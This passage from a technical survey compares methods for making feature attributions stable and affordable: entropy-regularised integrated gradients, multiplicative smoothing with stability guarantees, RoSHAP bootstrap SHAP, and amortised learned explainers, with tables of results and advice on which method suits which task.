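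The experiments also show that 50 copies don't remove all the sampling noise. Heatmaps made with 50 and 800 copies looked alike, but the pixel-by-pixel difference between them was more than five times as large for the ordinary classifier as for the robust one.

### Changing how integrated gradients divides the credit

Integrated gradients follows a path from a baseline to the input. At each step, it divides the change in the model's output among the pixels, roughly in proportion to their gradients, so noisy gradients produce noisy scores.

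Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, divide the change differently. If $\Delta f^{(k)}$ is the change in output at step $k$ and $g_i^{(k)}$ is the gradient for pixel $i$, the pixel's score is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_i^{(k)}\,\Delta f^{(k)},\qquad w_i^{(k)}=\frac{\exp\big((g_i^{(k)})^2/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((g_j^{(k)})^2/\tau\big)}.$$

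These weights are as even as possible (they have the highest entropy) for a given average squared gradient. A low temperature $\tau$ gives almost all the credit to the pixels with the largest gradients, while a very high one gives every pixel nearly the same share.

Input noise changes the explanation by altering both the model's output along the path and the weights. Myana and colleagues prove that, for a model with a smooth output and smooth gradients, the bound on the effect of the altered weights is proportional to $1/\tau$. The bound on the effect of the altered output does not depend on $\tau$. The method uses no random draws, so it has no sampling noise.

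They tested it by making 50 random changes to each of 100 photographs and recording the largest change in the explanation. The table gives this change in absolute terms and as a relative change divided by the image's relative change. Insertion measures fidelity by adding the highest-ranked pixels first and recording the model's confidence, so higher values are better. IDGI is an earlier method that weights pixels by their squared gradients.

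| Method | Absolute change, ResNet-101 | Relative change, ResNet-101 | Insertion, ResNet-101 | Absolute change, ViT | Relative change, ViT | Insertion, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.139 | 102.3 | 0.18 | 0.045 | 12.5 | 0.37 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.687 | 30.3 | 0.40 | 0.468 | 20.6 | 0.54 |
| Blur integrated gradients | 0.175 | 12.5 | 0.31 | 0.065 | 7.1 | 0.57 |
| IDGI | 0.010 | 18.7 | 0.49 | 0.009 | 15.9 | 0.69 |
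| Entropy-regularised | 0.00009 | 1.1 | 0.49 | 0.0003 | 4.9 | 0.69 |

Myana and colleagues report that their method is about 47 times as stable as the next best, averaged over eleven models and three measures. Much of this advantage comes from the scale of the scores. On the relative measure, their method was about 12 times as stable as the next best for ResNet-101 and only 1.4 times as stable for the vision transformer (ViT). Scale also affects how SmoothGrad compares with integrated gradients. On ResNet-101, SmoothGrad looks more stable in absolute terms but less stable in relative terms.

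Even the relative measure may make the new method look too stable. If every pixel receives a similar baseline share of the credit, that share makes the explanation larger and the relative change smaller, without making the pixel ranking more reliable. Comparing the rankings before and after adding noise would avoid this problem.

The nearly equal insertion scores are less reassuring than they look, because insertion depends only on how pixels are ranked, and at any single step the new method ranks them exactly as IDGI does. This is because a pixel with a larger squared gradient always receives a larger weight, whatever the temperature.

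Entropy-regularised scores can have the wrong size and sign even when their ranking is useful. For the model $f=2x_1-x_2$, the output rises from 0 at a baseline of (0, 0) to 1 at an input of (1, 1). Integrated gradients gives the exact scores, 2 and −1. With $\tau=3$, the value Myana and colleagues recommend, the entropy-regularised scores are 0.73 and 0.27, so the second feature gets a positive score although it lowers the output. With $\tau=300$, both scores are about 0.50, which is almost as uninformative as the output of an explainer that ignores its input.

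### Averaging over masked inputs to obtain a guarantee

*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) uses "stability" in a different sense, to mean that the prediction stays the same when features are added to the explanation. In one example, a vision model recognises a goldfish from the quarter of the image that SHAP ranks highest, but adding a single patch changes the prediction to an axolotl.

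This requirement partly protects against hindsight bias. In the sequence 8, 3, 8, 1, a mask that keeps only one 8 fails, because adding the 1 creates a tie. A mask that keeps both 8s passes, although it still leaves out the 1.

Checking every possible addition is impractical for a large input. Xue and colleagues therefore replace the classifier $h$ with a smoothed version that averages its class probabilities over random masks:

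$$f(x)=\mathbb E_s\big[h(x\odot s)\big],\qquad \Pr(s_i=1)=\lambda.$$

Each mask $s$ keeps a feature with probability $\lambda$ and sets it to zero otherwise. If someone adds one feature to the explanation, it survives the random mask only with probability $\lambda$, and in all other cases the classifier sees the same input as before. The addition can therefore change a class probability by at most $\lambda$. Adding $r$ features can lower the leading class by $r\lambda$ and raise its closest rival by the same amount, so the prediction is safe for up to

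$$r=\frac{p_A-p_B}{2\lambda}$$

added features, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the smoothed model's two highest class probabilities when it sees only the explanation. If these are 0.85 and 0.05 and $\lambda$ is 1/8, the formula gives 3.2, so the guarantee covers any three additional features. With $\lambda=1/4$ it covers only one, and above 1/2 it covers none.

A stronger guarantee therefore requires the classifier to work with most of its input missing. Xue and colleagues retrained their classifiers on masked inputs, but accuracy still fell as $\lambda$ decreased. The loss was largest for ResNet-50 and smaller for two transformers, one for images and one for text. The guarantee is also conservative, since attacks on the smoothed models often had to change up to half of the features to alter the prediction.

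The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier and does not cover input noise. If a few pixel values change, SHAP may select a different set of patches, which then needs its own guarantee.

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, offer a check that works on the original model. They add up to $r$ random features to an explanation many times and count how often the prediction survives. The number of trials needed to estimate this rate to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, is

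$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

150 trials are enough for an error of at most 0.10 with 90% confidence, regardless of how many features the input has. The check can miss a rare combination of features that changes the prediction, while the guarantee from smoothing would rule out such a combination.

In their image experiments, explanations from LIME and SHAP held more often than gradient-based ones when features were added. For a text model, the methods were harder to tell apart. Jin and colleagues also found that mild smoothing, which keeps at least half of the features on average, often made predictions more stable with little loss of accuracy. Smoothing this mild is too weak to give a useful guarantee like Xue and colleagues', so its benefit has to be measured.

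### Averaging over retrained models

All these methods explain one trained model or a smoothed version of it, but retraining the model on slightly different data can also change the explanation. *RoSHAP* (Xiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a leukaemia dataset with 72 patients and 7,129 gene measurements. Three models trained on different parts of the data all classified their test patients perfectly, but SHAP gave each a different list of top three genes.

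RoSHAP draws a random sample of the data with replacement, trains a new model on it, and computes SHAP values for the rows left out of the sample. For each feature, it adds up the absolute values over these rows. After many repetitions, it combines the totals into one score:

$$\mathrm{RoSHAP}_j=(1-P_0)\,\frac{m^2}{s}.$$

$P_0$ is the share of models in which feature $j$ has a total of zero, $m$ is the median of its non-zero totals, and $s$ is the standard deviation of all its totals. A feature with $m=10$, $s=2$ and $P_0=0$ scores 50. A feature with $m=12$, $s=8$ and $P_0=0.25$ scores only 13.5, despite its higher median.

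In a simulation with 600 rows and 1,000 features, only ten features carried information about the outcome. RoSHAP ranked eight of these in its top 12, whether it used 1,000 retrained models or ten. A single SHAP run ranked five in its top 12, according to the published rankings (the text gives the number as four), and gave the most informative feature a score of zero. When RoSHAP used ten models instead of 1,000, the lowest-ranked informative feature fell from 85th to 317th place.

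The zero from the single run may be correct, since that model may have relied on other features. RoSHAP is better suited to finding genes worth testing in a laboratory than to explaining why a particular model made a diagnosis. It addresses variation in the data and the trained model, but does not show how an explanation would change if one patient's measurements were slightly different.

### What the extra computation costs

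The methods need very different amounts of computation:

| Method | Computation |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | about 50 gradients per explanation |
| Entropy-regularised integrated gradients | 200 gradients per explanation, each step within about 25% of the time for ordinary integrated gradients |
| Integrated gradients combined with SmoothGrad | 10,000 gradients per explanation |
| Multiplicative smoothing | 64 model runs for every prediction |
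| RoSHAP | 10 to 1,000 retrained models, which can serve the whole dataset |

Multiplicative smoothing requires many classifier runs when the explanation method itself makes many queries. Each query to the smoothed model takes 64 runs of the original classifier, so KernelSHAP with 2,000 masks would need 128,000 runs to explain one prediction. The 64 runs give the smoothed output exactly, because Xue and colleagues derive the whole smoothing mask from a single random number, which leaves only 64 possible smoothing masks to average.

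For comparison, *Learn to Rank* shows what amortisation requires. It trains a network to score every pixel of an image in one pass. The training objective combines the insertion test with a deletion test, in which removing the highest-ranked regions should quickly lower the classifier's confidence. Strictly ordering the regions would give the network no useful gradient, so during training a region can partly occupy several ranks at once.

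The method can also refine the explanation of an image by taking a few more training steps on that image alone. The table gives the results for a vision transformer on 50,000 photographs. TIS, ViT-CX and MDA are per-instance methods that query the model on altered images, and MDA optimises each explanation separately. LeGrad uses gradients of the model's attention scores.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Seconds per image |
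|---|---|---|---|
| LeGrad | 0.167 | 0.567 | 0.006 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 0.251 |
| ViT-CX | 0.175 | 0.571 | 0.860 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 1.167 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 13.645 |
| Learned explainer | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.016 |
| Learned explainer, three refinement steps | 0.122 | 0.649 | 0.547 |

Without refinement, the learned explainer matched MDA on insertion and was slightly better on deletion, in about a thousandth of the time. TIS did better than the learned explainer on insertion. With three refinement steps, the learned explainer came out ahead on both measures but took about 34 times as long as a single pass.

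These measures favour an explainer trained to do well on them. On a measure that also accounts for the size of the scores, MDA did slightly better than the unrefined explainer (0.497 against 0.471). The learned explainer came first on a measure designed to stop the shape of the removed region from revealing information. None of these tests compares explanations before and after input noise. Refinement uses no random draws, so it adds no sampling noise, but optimising for a single image could make the explanation more sensitive to small changes in that image.

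Training takes 4.5 hours on four graphics processors. The time saved per explanation makes up for this after about 1,200 explanations compared with MDA, 14,000 with TIS and 19,000 with ViT-CX. With three refinement steps, each explanation saves less time, so the figures for TIS and ViT-CX rise to 26,000 and 52,000.

These figures are based on elapsed time. Counting the time of all four processors makes them about four times as large, or roughly 4,800 to 77,000 explanations without refinement. The choice of comparison method matters even more. Compared with integrated gradients, the unrefined explainer would need about 69,000 explanations to recover its elapsed training time. Compared with LeGrad, it would never recover that time, because LeGrad is faster and needs no training, though it is less accurate on both measures. Halving the number of masked images per training example cut training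 to about two hours, with only a small loss of accuracy.

### Which method suits which task?

For a single audit, such as a dispute over one loan refusal, a per-instance method is the better choice. Training an explainer isn't worthwhile for one explanation, and even a slow estimate with thousands of KernelSHAP masks usually takes minutes instead of hours. The auditor can repeat the calculation until the scores settle, then explain a few realistic variations of the application to see how much input noise changes them. A smoothed explanation is less suitable because the dispute is about what the original model did. To find out whether the bank's models generally depend on a certain feature, the auditor should instead retrain the model several times, as RoSHAP does.

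An amortised explainer suits a large stream of similar inputs, such as hundreds of thousands of product photographs passing through the same classifier. The computation saved across so many explanations outweighs the computation used for training, and similar inputs give the network many examples to learn from. The same photograph also gets the same explanation every time. But any systematic error affects the whole stream, so the operator should regularly compare a random sample of explanations with accurate per-instance ones. The explainer also needs retraining when the classifier changes, so an explainer for a classifier that changes every week may never produce enough explanations to make the training worthwhile.

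Rare or shifted inputs need a per-instance method, or at least refinement, because the training data contain few similar cases and an amortised explainer may return an explanation typical of other inputs. *Learn to Rank* shows a related failure. It retrained a classifier on photographs in which every image of sunglasses contained a small white circle, and the classifier learned to rely on the circle. An explainer trained on the original classifier still highlighted the usual features of sunglasses, but its explanation shifted towards the circle within five refinement steps, because refinement queried the new classifier. When only some inputs are rare or shifted, an uncertainty score like those in *Selective Explanations* can pick out the ones that need this extra computation.
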